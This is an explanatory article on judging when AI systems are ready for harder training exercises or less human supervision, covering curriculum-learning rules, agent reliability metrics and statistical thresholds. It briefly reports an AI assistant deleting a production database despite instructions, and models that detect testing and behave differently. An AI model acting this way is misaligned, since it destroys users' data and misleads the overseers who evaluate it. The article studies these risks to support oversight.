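# Deciding when an AI system is ready for harder tasks: stability metrics and human assessment

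## What it means for an AI system to be ready for harder tasks

Developers train AI systems on increasingly hard exercises, and users give the finished systems longer tasks with less supervision. At each step, someone has to judge whether the system is ready. It is ready for a particular harder task, or a particular reduction in supervision, if the people responsible can accept how often it would fail and how much harm those failures would do. For example, suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs by itself, has spent a month making small fixes to a software team's product. A developer read every fix before it went in, and nearly all of them were good. The team now has to decide whether to let the agent make larger changes that nobody reads first.

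Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, changed its position on letting AI approve code changes in 2026. When it launched an automatic code reviewer in March, it said that approving a change was "still a human call", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. By November it was offering customers an agent that approves routine changes under a policy each team writes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). Anthropic advises most customers to start that agent in a mode where it only observes.

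Anthropic's Claude Code team already matches the amount of human review to the risk of each change. It aims for the least human review time that does not raise incidents or reverts (changes the team has to undo), according to Wang (2026) in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The Japanese trade publication @IT reports in *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* that Claude writes about 90% of the team's code and a classifier sorts each change by risk. Changes to documentation or wording need no human approval once they pass the automatic checks, ordinary product changes need one person's approval, and the riskiest need two. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. These results are encouraging, but the automatic reviewing was also developing over that period, so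 they don't isolate the effect of dropping human approval. Reverts also leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

### Harder training and greater autonomy

Promotion, in the sense of moving a system up, covers two rather different acts.

During training, the exercises get harder and the system changes in response. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the version behind the recent gains, in which developers reward a model for solving problems correctly. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard vocabulary, in which a policy is the rule by which the system picks an action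 in each situation, and the return is the sum of the rewards it collects until the attempt ends. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. If the reward is 1 for a solved exercise and 0 for a failed one, the average return is the success rate, and a plot of the success rate against the amount of training is called a training curve, or learning curve.

A curriculum is the order in which a system trains on tasks of different difficulty. Narvekar and colleagues illustrate it with Quick Chess, a game for teaching children chess. The learner begins on a five-by-five board with only pawns, then gets a king to protect, then more pieces and bigger boards until the game is full chess. To find out whether a curriculum helped, researchers measure how much better the system starts on the final task than one trained from scratch (the jumpstart), how soon it reaches a chosen level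 (the time to threshold) and what level it finally reaches (the asymptotic performance). The result can depend on whether they count the time spent training on the earlier tasks, since leaving it out makes the curriculum look better.

In use, a promotion can change only what people allow the system to do, and not the system itself. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person checking or approving its steps. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch that off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. So they were still supervising the agent, but more by interrupting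 it and less by approving each action in advance.

In training, a system is ready for a harder task if it will learn from it, roughly speaking, while in use it must do the task well enough. The acceptable failure rate is therefore much higher in training. A system that fails a new exercise nine times in ten may be ready to train on it, because the reward can reinforce the one attempt that succeeds. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for an agent working on a customer's database.

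The coding team's decision would both give the system larger tasks and end human review of its work. A month of small, reviewed fixes gives little evidence of how the system would handle either change.

### Can it, will it every time, and will it unwatched?

The word "ready" also runs together three questions about the system, and they need different evidence.

The easiest question to settle is whether the agent can make a larger change at all. A team can let it try some while a reviewer checks the results, and one correct change is enough to show that it can.

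Solving a task once does not show that an agent will solve it consistently. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of tests for coding agents, gives each agent three attempts at every task and compares the share of tasks it solves at least once with the share it solves all three times. The first share is typically two to three times the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that even an average success rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents both succeed on 90% of attempts. One always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, so a team can learn which tasks those are and assign a reviewer to them. The other can fail on any task, and its chance of getting a given task right five times in a row is about 59% (0.9⁵).

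Readiness also depends on how the agent behaves when nobody checks. One worry is the rare, serious action that has little to do with average skill. Rabanser and colleagues cite the AI assistant of the software company Replit, which deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. They also concede that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated (its stated confidence matches its results) while pursuing goals its user never intended. Supervised behaviour may also be a poor guide to unsupervised behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that some models can detect that they are being tested and act differently, though most of the evidence comes from laboratory settings and its bearing on ordinary use is uncertain.

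The coding team has a more mundane version of this problem. Its good month came from an agent working with a developer who reviewed its fixes. If the developer quietly corrected one fix in fifteen, the product's health doesn't show what the agent would have done to it alone.

### Steady and wrong

An AI system can easily be steady without being competent, though in people the two often go together. *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can improve software without altering what it does, includes an agent whose overall score was zero on all five runs.

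How reliably an agent finishes its work can be a misleading sign of readiness. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 real software bugs. GPT-5, a 2025 model, submitted a fix on every run, and 44% of its fixes passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its fixes failed. The failed fixes for a bug resembled one another far more than they resembled fixes for unrelated bugs, which suggests that the model misread the problem in the same way each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a fix on only 70% of its runs but had a higher overall success rate, 50%, so choosing between the two by completion rate would have favored the worse model.

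Newer models will have different percentages, but the trap will remain because it comes from what people can observe. Mehta notes that in everyday use teams seldom have a reliable test for each fix, so they check whether the agent finished. Running the agent again and getting the same answer helps rule out chance errors, but not a misunderstanding that the agent repeats every time. The same ambiguity occurs in training, where the success rate can be equally stable at 95% and at 5%, although the system at 95% has probably mastered its exercises and the one at 5% is stuck.

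### What each mistake costs

A system that is given harder tasks too early fails at them. During training, this wastes computing time on exercises too hard to yield any reward, and in use it can lead to a deleted database or more serious damage.

Promoting a system too late is harder to notice than promoting it too early. In training, the system keeps repeating what it already does perfectly. In use, people keep checking work that no longer needs it. According to ITPro, Anthropic complained in March that developers were skimming many changes they should have read closely. Reviewers have limited attention, and if they must approve every spelling correction, they have less left for important changes, so holding an agent back is not automatically safe.

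Anthropic believes that AI systems are often given harder tasks later than they could handle them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". From October 2025 to January 2026, the length of Claude Code's longest working stretches (the top one in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were catching up with what existing models could already do. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. I think this evidence is only suggestive. It comes from a company's study of its own product, and the public usage figures show that users let Claude Code work for longer but don't measure whether the work was good.

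How sure a team must be before it promotes a system depends on how these two costs compare. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the system is ready. Call the cost of promoting an unready system *E* (for early) and the cost of holding back a ready one *L* (for late). Promoting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Promotion is the cheaper bet when

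*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

How confident someone should be before giving an AI system harder tasks depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer who moves a system to harder exercises too soon wastes a $20,000 training run, and one who waits too long wastes $10,000 on easy exercises. The developer should go ahead if they are more than 67% confident that the system is ready. Now suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let an agent set drug doses with no pharmacist checking them. If harm to a patient is valued at $5 million and keeping the pharmacist for another month costs $10,000, the hospital needs to be 99.8% confident. If both are 90% confident, the developer should go ahead and the hospital should wait.

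Here *p* is confidence that the system is good enough, not its success rate. A hospital could be quite certain that an agent succeeds 90% of the time and therefore certain that it isn't ready. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

This calculation is crude because it ignores the evidence that waiting produces, which is a reason to wait somewhat longer than the formula recommends when an early mistake would be permanent. It also treats the cost of a mistake as fixed, though a team can often reduce it. If a switch that turns off a faulty feature cuts the cost of an early promotion from $500,000 to $20,000, and the cost of delay stays at $10,000, the confidence required drops from 98% to 67%. According to @IT, the Claude Code team took this approach by investing heavily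 in undoing mistakes quickly, and Anthropic's employees usually get new features before customers do. A switch doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that such actions made up 0.8%, or about 8,000, of a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models.

Before a wide release, AI developers also ask the reverse question, whether a model has become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Here a high score is a reason for caution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with extra protections against theft and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for those protections, but could not rule it out. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The arithmetic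 above supports this approach. If missing a dangerous ability would be a hundred times as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard, the safeguard is worth having once the probability of the ability passes about 1%.

### Four answers

Researchers who automate curricula would make training harder automatically when measured success or progress reaches a set mark. For systems in use, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sealed-off trial, though they want such scores to complement human oversight. Others would leave the decision to people who have examined the system or worked with it. That is already close to common practice. In a Rochester Institute of Technology study of 25,264 agent-written code changes, described in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026),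 a single developer reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's work in 78.9% of cases. A third approach requires both fixed conditions and a person's approval. GitLab's *Redesign how your team ships software with AI agents* (2026) describes a version with four stages, in which a team may not skip a stage, must support each step with evidence from the stage before, and keeps a named person accountable throughout.

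## The view that learning curves should decide when training gets harder

Researchers who automate curricula use software to track a learning-dynamics indicator, a measurement of how the system is changing during training, such as its recent success rate or the slope of that rate. The software uses this indicator to decide when to raise the difficulty, so a person doesn't have to approve each increase.

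One argument for letting learning curves decide is speed. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI project in which a simulated hand accumulated roughly 13,000 years of practice over several months. No team could have watched more than a small fraction of it. An automatic rule is also much easier to repeat than a researcher's feeling that the system looks ready. Two laboratories that apply the same rule to the same results will make the same decision about when to promote the system, and either can rerun the training with a stricter threshold to see what difference it makes.

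Supporters also doubt that people know what a machine will find hard. A common curriculum orders tasks from easy to hard and sets a score the learner must reach before moving on. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, object that the right score may be unknown or may differ between tasks, and that some tasks have no single order of difficulty. For example, a researcher can only guess whether a learner will find it harder to add a nine-digit number to a two-digit one or to add two six-digit numbers. The learner's scores on both kinds of sum will show which is harder for it at that point in its training.

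Mistakes are also cheap to correct, because a rule that promotes a learner too early can move it back down an hour later.

### Moving up after enough successes

The simplest rule promotes a learner once its success rate over a recent window of attempts passes a threshold. OpenAI used a version of it for the robot hand, under the name automatic domain randomization. The hand learned entirely in simulation, and no simulation matches a real robot exactly, so the team varied the simulated physics in the hope that the hand would learn to cope with whatever it met. In this setting, a harder task is a wider range of possible worlds. The procedure has four steps:

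1. Training starts in a single simulated world, with physical values that match measurements of the real robot.
2. The software picks one property at random, such as friction, and sets it to the lowest or highest value that training currently allows. The other properties take random values within their current ranges.
3. The hand practises in that world. The software records how many goals it reaches before it drops the cube, runs out of time or succeeds 50 times in a row.
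4. When enough scores have built up for that limit, the software averages them and clears the record. If the average reaches an upper threshold, the range widens by a fixed step. If it falls to a lower threshold, the range narrows. Otherwise nothing changes.

The rule can therefore make training easier as well as harder, and it tests the learner at the edge of what it already practises, where weakness is most likely to show. By the end of training, gravity in the simulated worlds ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

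Akkaya and colleagues compared the automatic rule with ranges that people had chosen by hand. The task was to turn a block to one target position after another, up to 50 times in a row, and both versions trained for about 14 days. In simulation the hand-chosen ranges did slightly better, averaging 42.5 successes against 40.5. On the real robot, over ten trials each, they averaged 2.7 successes against 13.3 for the automatic rule. That gap is large even for ten trials, but the team had changed its hardware without retuning the hand-chosen ranges to match. In earlier work, after months of manual tuning, the team had averaged 18.8 successes on the same task. The automatic rule passed that figure only with much more training, when it reached 32.0. The comparison therefore shows that the automatic rule beat out-of-date human settings, which is useful to know but does not establish that it beats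 careful manual tuning.

A second experiment tested whether the gradual widening mattered, or only the final range. The team trained new policies from scratch, each with the range fixed at one of four widths. The policy trained with automatic widening learned faster than all of them, and the wider the fixed range, the slower the learning. This is good evidence for starting easy. It is weaker evidence for the threshold itself, because no other run widened the range on a different timetable.

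People still chose the properties to vary, both thresholds, the size of each step and the number of scores to average.

### Passing by luck

A rule that reads a success rate from a limited number of attempts will sometimes promote a learner that has merely been lucky. Suppose a learner truly solves 70% of its exercises and must get 16 out of 20 right, or 80%, to move up. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least 16 successes is

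*P*(*X* ≥ 16) = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(20 − *k*), summed over *k* = 16 to 20, ≈ 0.24.

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 attempts succeed. A 24% chance of error might be tolerable if the learner took the test only once, but training continues after a failed window. Over ten separate windows, the chance of passing at least one is 1 − 0.7625¹⁰, or about 93%, so a rule that appears to require 80% will very likely promote this learner within 200 attempts. If the software recalculates the rate after every attempt, the chance is even higher, because it checks those ten windows and the ones that overlap them.

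Requiring 80 out of 100 keeps the required success rate the same but cuts the chance of passing a single window to about 2%. The same 200 attempts now contain only two separate windows, so the chance of a false promotion over that stretch is about 3%. A learner that is ready is also more likely to pass the longer window. If its true success rate is 85%, it will pass the long window 93% of the time and the short one 83%.

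Longer averaging windows take longer to show improvement. If a learner suddenly improves from 70% to 90%, a rolling average over 20 attempts should reach 80% after about ten more attempts, while an average over 100 needs about fifty. The delay hardly matters for a simulated hand, but it matters a good deal if each attempt is an hour of programming. Requiring the learner to pass two short windows in a row is a compromise. A 70% learner passes any given pair only 6% of the time, but over ten windows it has about a 36% chance of passing two in a row at least once.

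Errors like these were tolerable under OpenAI's rule because each promotion changed one property by one small step, and performance below the lower threshold could reverse it. A rule that doubled the difficulty at every promotion would need far longer windows. These calculations don't help detect changes in the learner that aren't reflected in its success rate.

### Following the slope

Setting a threshold requires knowing what a good score is. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, point out that researchers often don't know this, and that waiting for the learning curve to flatten instead is difficult because the curve is noisy. They propose tracking learning progress, the rate at which performance on a task is changing, and having the learner practise most on the task it is improving at fastest. When the learner masters that task, its curve flattens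 and practice shifts to the task it is now improving at fastest, so no one has to define a pass mark.

One version of the method keeps the last few scores on each task and fits a straight line through them. If the learner scored *xᵢ* at time *tᵢ*, and *x̄* and *t̄* are the averages, the slope of the line is

slope = Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)(*xᵢ* − *x̄*) / Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)².

Scores of 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% at five successive times give a slope of five percentage points per step. The software smooths these slopes with a running average and usually picks the task with the largest one. It occasionally picks a task at random, so that a neglected task can be tried again once it has become learnable. Matiisen and colleagues ignore the sign of the slope, because a falling score means that the learner is forgetting the task and should return to it.

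The method's weakness is that a slope of zero can mean the learner has either mastered the task or become stuck.

*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes how this affects training on two tasks, where learning the first makes the second easier to learn. At the start the learner fails at both tasks, so both slopes are zero and the software divides practice equally. Half the practice goes to a task that the learner can't yet begin to learn, and the waste grows with the number of tasks. Later, the learner becomes nearly perfect at the first task, but its scores still vary slightly. Software that ignores the sign of the slope counts this variation as progress. The second task still shows no progress, so practice stays on the first. The paper suggests basing the rule on how far the learner has mastered each task. That resolves the ambiguity, but it requires deciding what counts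 as mastery, which following the slope was meant to avoid.

Graves and colleagues measure progress over a single training step instead of a series of scores. Their networks assign a probability to the right answer, and the loss, *L*, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a better prediction has a lower loss. They define prediction gain as

*L*(*x*, *θ*) − *L*(*x*, *θ′*),

where *x* is a training example and *θ* and *θ′* are the network's adjustable numbers before and after training on it. If the probability of the right answer rises from 25% to 50%, the gain is about 0.69. If it rises from 90% to 95%, the gain is about 0.05, and if it stays at a tenth of a percent the gain is zero, so this measure has the same blind spot. The software divides the gain by the time the example took to process, then treats the choice of task like a gambler's choice among slot machines whose payouts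 keep changing. It plays the machines that have paid well lately and occasionally tries the others.

There are several ways to take this measurement. If the aim is to master a final task, an obvious one is to measure how much each exercise improves performance on that task. Graves and colleagues found that this measure tends to be very noisy. It also makes little sense early on, when no exercise will improve the learner's score on the final task yet.

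The results were good but not overwhelming. In some of Graves and colleagues' experiments, choosing tasks automatically halved the time a network needed to reach a satisfactory level. Matiisen and colleagues used an automatic curriculum to train networks to add nine-digit numbers, and it beat the best existing hand-made one. When they varied the lengths of the two numbers separately, a hand-made curriculum was hard to beat, and even choosing tasks at random did well. They also trained an agent to cross rooms separated by walls and lava in Minecraft. An agent that practised only the hardest maze learned nothing, while the automatic curriculum about matched a hand-tuned one. It seems fair to conclude that the method can save researchers the work of designing a curriculum, with little or no loss in performance. That benefit is real, but smaller than one would expect from the claim that people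 can't judge difficulty.

### Practising what the learner solves half the time

Recent work on language models often uses a different indicator, which comes from how developers train them. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The model becomes more likely to repeat attempts that beat the average. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, no reward differs from the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

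When the reward is 1 or 0, the average reward is the model's success rate on the problem, *p*. A success lies 1 − *p* above it and a failure lies *p* below it, so the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

For a success rate *p*, the variance *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when *p* = 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when *p* is 0.9 or 0.1, and to zero when success or failure is certain. If a model makes eight attempts at a problem it solves half the time, the chance that all eight have the same result is less than 1%. At a success rate of 95%, the chance is about 66%, and those groups of attempts would be wasted. At 10%, it is about 43%, so practice at that rate is less efficient but not useless.

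A rule that prefers problems the model solves about half the time needs no pass mark and no human ranking. It also works when the learning curve is flat, as long as the model solves something some of the time. But variance measures how much the results differ, which isn't quite the same as how much there is to learn. A model that guesses at yes-or-no questions will be right half the time, which gives the highest possible variance. The rule also treats a problem the model solves nine times in ten the same as one it solves one time in ten.

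Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) built the preference into METIS, a method described in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. Before attempting a problem, the model predicts how much its results will vary. Its prompt includes a few recent problems and the actual variance of its results on them. The software selects the problems with the highest predicted variance for the model to attempt, and the training rewards both correct solutions and accurate predictions.

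They compared METIS with random choice and three other curricula, using models of four to eight billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. In all six comparisons, three in mathematics and three in programming, METIS beat random choice by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points and took 19% to 68% less time to reach its best score. On an easy set of problems, where ordinary training soon had the model succeeding nearly every time, METIS kept finding problems that the model solved about half the time.

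The time saved is more impressive than the gain in accuracy, and the benefits may come less from the self-assessment than from the preference for half-solved problems. A rival method called PCL, which uses a separate model to pick the problems, scored 35.4% to METIS's 35.7% in one mathematics comparison and 53.5% to METIS's 53.4% in one programming comparison. METIS's largest time saving was 67.9%, and PCL saved 68.5% in the same comparison. But PCL was less dependable, and in another comparison it took more than twice as long as random choice.

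Letting the model judge its own exercises also made training unstable when Zheng and colleagues gave the prediction reward too much weight, and the predictions collapsed towards the maximum of 0.25. This did not happen when the weight was low. The researchers also tried METIS on tasks that require a model to call other software over several turns. The average score rose from 46.7% to 49.8%, but this time training took longer, 4.9 hours instead of 4.2.

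### Whether easy-to-hard is the right order

All these rules assume that the order of the exercises matters, and the threshold rule also assumes that easier ones should come first. Two other studies from 2026 tested those assumptions directly, with conflicting results.

Tang, Inamdar and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up*, define difficulty by what other models can do. They order a series of models from weak to strong and look for transitional problems, which every model below a certain level fails and every model at or above that level solves. A weak model's lucky success therefore disqualifies a problem instead of making it look easy, which is a sensible guard against the kind of error in the calculation above.

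For chess, they used eleven strength levels of Maia-2, a program that can imitate human players at different ratings. They then trained it on transitional problems in rising order, in falling order and at random. Rising order beat random order by a relative 9.9% on positions from ordinary games and 6.0% on puzzles. When they trained the program on puzzles from a single level, it usually improved most with the level just above its own. In school mathematics, rising order also did better for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a smaller model, it roughly tied with random practice on the full set of problems. The mathematics runs lasted only 8 to 15 training steps, so they are weak evidence about longer runs.

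Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, found that no training order was best in every case. They sorted 20,000 mathematics problems by several measures of difficulty, trained three language models on them from easy to hard and from hard to easy, and tested the models on five sets of 512 problems. When they sorted by the number of reasoning steps, the better direction differed between models. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 25.8% on a hard test called MATH after training from few steps to many, 19.5% after the reverse, and 21.7% after random order. Mistral 7B did best on an easier test, GSM8K, when the problems with the most steps came first, scoring 65.6%, against 59.8% for the opposite order and 60.4% for random order.

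Many of the smaller differences in these results are probably noise. On a test of 512 problems, chance typically moves a score near 60% by about two points. But two models showed six-point gaps in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a learner must master easy material before it can use hard material.

The half-solved rule does better in the same data. Jia and colleagues also sorted problems by *p*(1 − *p*). Putting the high-variance problems first beat the reverse order in 12 of 15 comparisons and random order in 13 of 15. These models were learning from worked solutions, so they could learn something even from problems they always failed. The result therefore doesn't follow automatically from the argument about comparing attempts.

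Neither study tested live promotion, since both fixed the order before training began. If anything, the differences between models support basing promotion on the learner's own results, because a fixed order that suits one model can hold another back. They also weaken the idea that a learner has to be ready before it is given hard exercises, since those can sometimes come first.

### What people think is hard

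Some direct evidence supports the claim that human guesses about difficulty are poor. In the chess experiments, Tang and colleagues also sorted problems by measures that make sense to a person. Sorting by the number of legal moves made the program 7.3% worse than random order. Sorting by solution length, or by the puzzle's rating among human players, made little difference.

In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, presented at the neural networks conference ESANN 2026, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage compared human and model signals of difficulty. They used a task that involves deciding how the second sentence in a pair relates to the first, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it. For about 3,600 pairs, they measured properties that people associate with difficult text, such as length, rare words and complicated grammar, and recorded how three older language models performed on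 each pair during training. The text properties were almost uncorrelated with the models' performance, with correlations no larger than 0.05 in size. Together, the text measures explained less than a tenth of the variation in how hard the pairs were for the models.

Disagreement among people who had labelled the pairs was more informative. Where the labellers disagreed, the models tended to be less confident and more often wrong, though the correlations were still weak, at 0.24 to 0.30 in absolute value. Guesses based on how a task looks are a poor guide to its difficulty, and the results of people who have attempted it are a somewhat better one. People who argue for automation tend to overlook this difference. Researchers have separately tried having a person watch the learner and adjust the exercises, which neither measure involves.

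### From skills to values

One proposal, posted on a public web forum, would extend the idea from skills to values. A model would train on harder moral cases only once its judgements on simpler ones looked stable. This stage would come before the usual training on human ratings, which the author thinks shapes a model's outward behaviour without giving it a stable underlying structure.

The model would first have to give consistent yes-or-no answers on a set of core principles. It would then receive a small batch of harder cases, such as conflicts between a person's autonomy and someone else's control, and explain each of its judgements. A human mentor would clarify the principles or add missing distinctions. The model would move on to a more complex batch if its judgements stayed stable, and otherwise go back to the basic principles without penalty.

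The evidence for this is very thin. It comes from one pair of small simulated networks, neither of them a language model, which ran on random noise for 100 hours. One also received weak nudges meant to represent principles, and the author reports that the system reached a stable state. When the two networks later received the same text, some of their internal signals moved together and others did not. Those signals are patterns of activity, not moral judgements, and neither network went through the staged cases, so the promotion rule remains untested.

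More data of this kind wouldn't solve another problem. OpenAI's software could check whether the robot hand had turned the block, but measuring stability doesn't show whether a moral judgement is right. A model that approved of every action put to it would be perfectly stable, and would qualify for harder cases unless the mentor stepped in.

As a proper test, the author suggests training the same small language model twice, once in the ordinary way and once with an added objective that rewards internal stability. Both versions would then get the same training on human ratings. Researchers would compare how many ratings each version needed, how much reasoning ability it kept, and how consistently it applied its principles.

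## The view that measured reliability should decide how much autonomy a system gets

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University think measurements should inform how much a trained system is allowed to do by itself, but they consider average success a poor measure to rely on. When a person reviews an agent's work, a bad suggestion is merely annoying because the reviewer can discard it, but without review the same suggestion reaches a customer or changes a database. Organisations should therefore demand more reliability as they grant a system more autonomy.

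The Princeton researchers borrow their approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a system needs more than a good average to be certified. It must also behave the same way each time, cope with faults, fail in ways that engineers can anticipate, and keep the damage within limits. The researchers turned these requirements into four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety), which they measure with twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, so an organisation could set a minimum for any of them.

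### The twelve metrics

Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task under identical conditions. For the main metric, the researchers run each task several times and record the agent's success rate on it, *p̂ₜ*. Over *T* tasks, the score is

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂ₜ* − 1)².

An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task scores 1, and so does an agent that fails on all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. If an airline's agent has a low score because it approves a refund request only three times out of five, two customers in identical circumstances can get different answers. Three further metrics compare the types of action the agent takes across runs, their order, and the time and money it uses.

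Robustness is the agent's accuracy under some disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when the researchers reword the instructions, the score is 0.9. They also measure it when tools fail and when data arrives in a different format.

Predictability depends on how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, and compute

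*P* = 1 − (1/*T*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *cᵢ* is its confidence on task *i* and *yᵢ* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. Its confidence is right on average but gives no clue about which results to check, and it scores 0.79. If it instead reported 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.97. A team could then let it act alone when it was confident and send the remaining tasks to a person, which is a more useful kind of promotion than all or nothing. Two separate metrics cover how well confidence matches the success rate (calibration) and how well it separates successes from failures (discrimination).

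Safety, in the narrow sense used here, combines how often the agent breaks a rule with how much harm that does. Another language model reads the record of each task and looks for violations, which count as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity. The safety score is

*S* = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety because an average can hide a rare disaster, and they treat safety as a separate hard limit. But their safety score can also hide a rare disaster. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of them. An organisation that cares about disasters would do better to set a limit on severe violations alone.

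### What fifteen models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative, who can change bookings and issue refunds. Each model attempted every task five times.

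Accuracy rose a good deal over those two years, but reliability rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but they still often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Most coped well with broken tools, yet many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. On GAIA's harder levels, most models' costs became less predictable and their confidence became slightly less informative. Scores from easy tasks would therefore overstate how reliable an agent will be on harder ones.

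Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion website, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. It also explains a correction to the consistency formula, which originally gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Any organisation that had set a minimum score under the old formula would have had to reset it.

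The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is a little weaker than it looks. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and it had little room to rise because every robustness score is 0.84 or higher. The overall score is also not fully independent of accuracy. If an agent always reports complete certainty, its predictability score equals its success rate. The six most accurate agents on the tracker are also the six most reliable.

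On outcome consistency alone, the four agents at the top of the tracker score between 0.81 and 0.87. With five runs per task, a score of 0.84 means that between a sixth and a quarter of the tasks had mixed results, which is a lot for an agent working unsupervised. The least accurate agent is right only 16.7% of the time but scores 0.80, while an agent that is right 71.1% of the time scores 0.71. The less accurate agent is consistent mainly because it keeps failing, so a minimum for consistency makes sense only alongside a minimum for accuracy.

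### Succeeding on every attempt

Another measure, pass^k, puts the two together. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If *pₜ* is the chance of success on task *t*, then

pass^k = (1/*T*) Σ *pₜ*^*k*.

The two agents described earlier both succeed on 90% of attempts. The erratic one, which can fail on any task, has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The steady one, which always fails the same tenth of its tasks, has a pass^8 of 90%. Any other agent with a 90% average falls between these extremes. Developers also quote a measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. This measure reverses the ranking, because the erratic agent's pass@8 is almost 100%, while the steady agent's is still 90%.

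The steady agent is more stable, but if nobody has noticed which tasks it always fails, every customer with that kind of request gets the wrong answer. A second run is more likely to expose the erratic agent's mistakes, because that agent fails the same task twice in a row only 1% of the time. So a high pass^k is a reason to grant autonomy on tasks the agent has been shown to solve, but a much weaker reason to grant it on new ones.

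Rabanser and colleagues accept that, at the limit, a capable enough agent is also reliable, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. With an average success rate of 99.9%, pass^8 can't fall below 99.2%, so a separate measure of reliability would reveal little. They argue that the measure is still needed because models are nowhere near that level on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones.

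### How many clean trials a threshold needs

Suppose an organisation decides that an agent may work alone if it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. Even a record with no failures can be weak evidence that the agent meets that standard.

If the true failure rate is *f* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

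(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty clean trials rule out failure rates above roughly 10%, and 300 rule out rates above 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. If a coding agent made 60 fixes in a month without a mistake, the team could only say that it probably fails less than 5% of the time.

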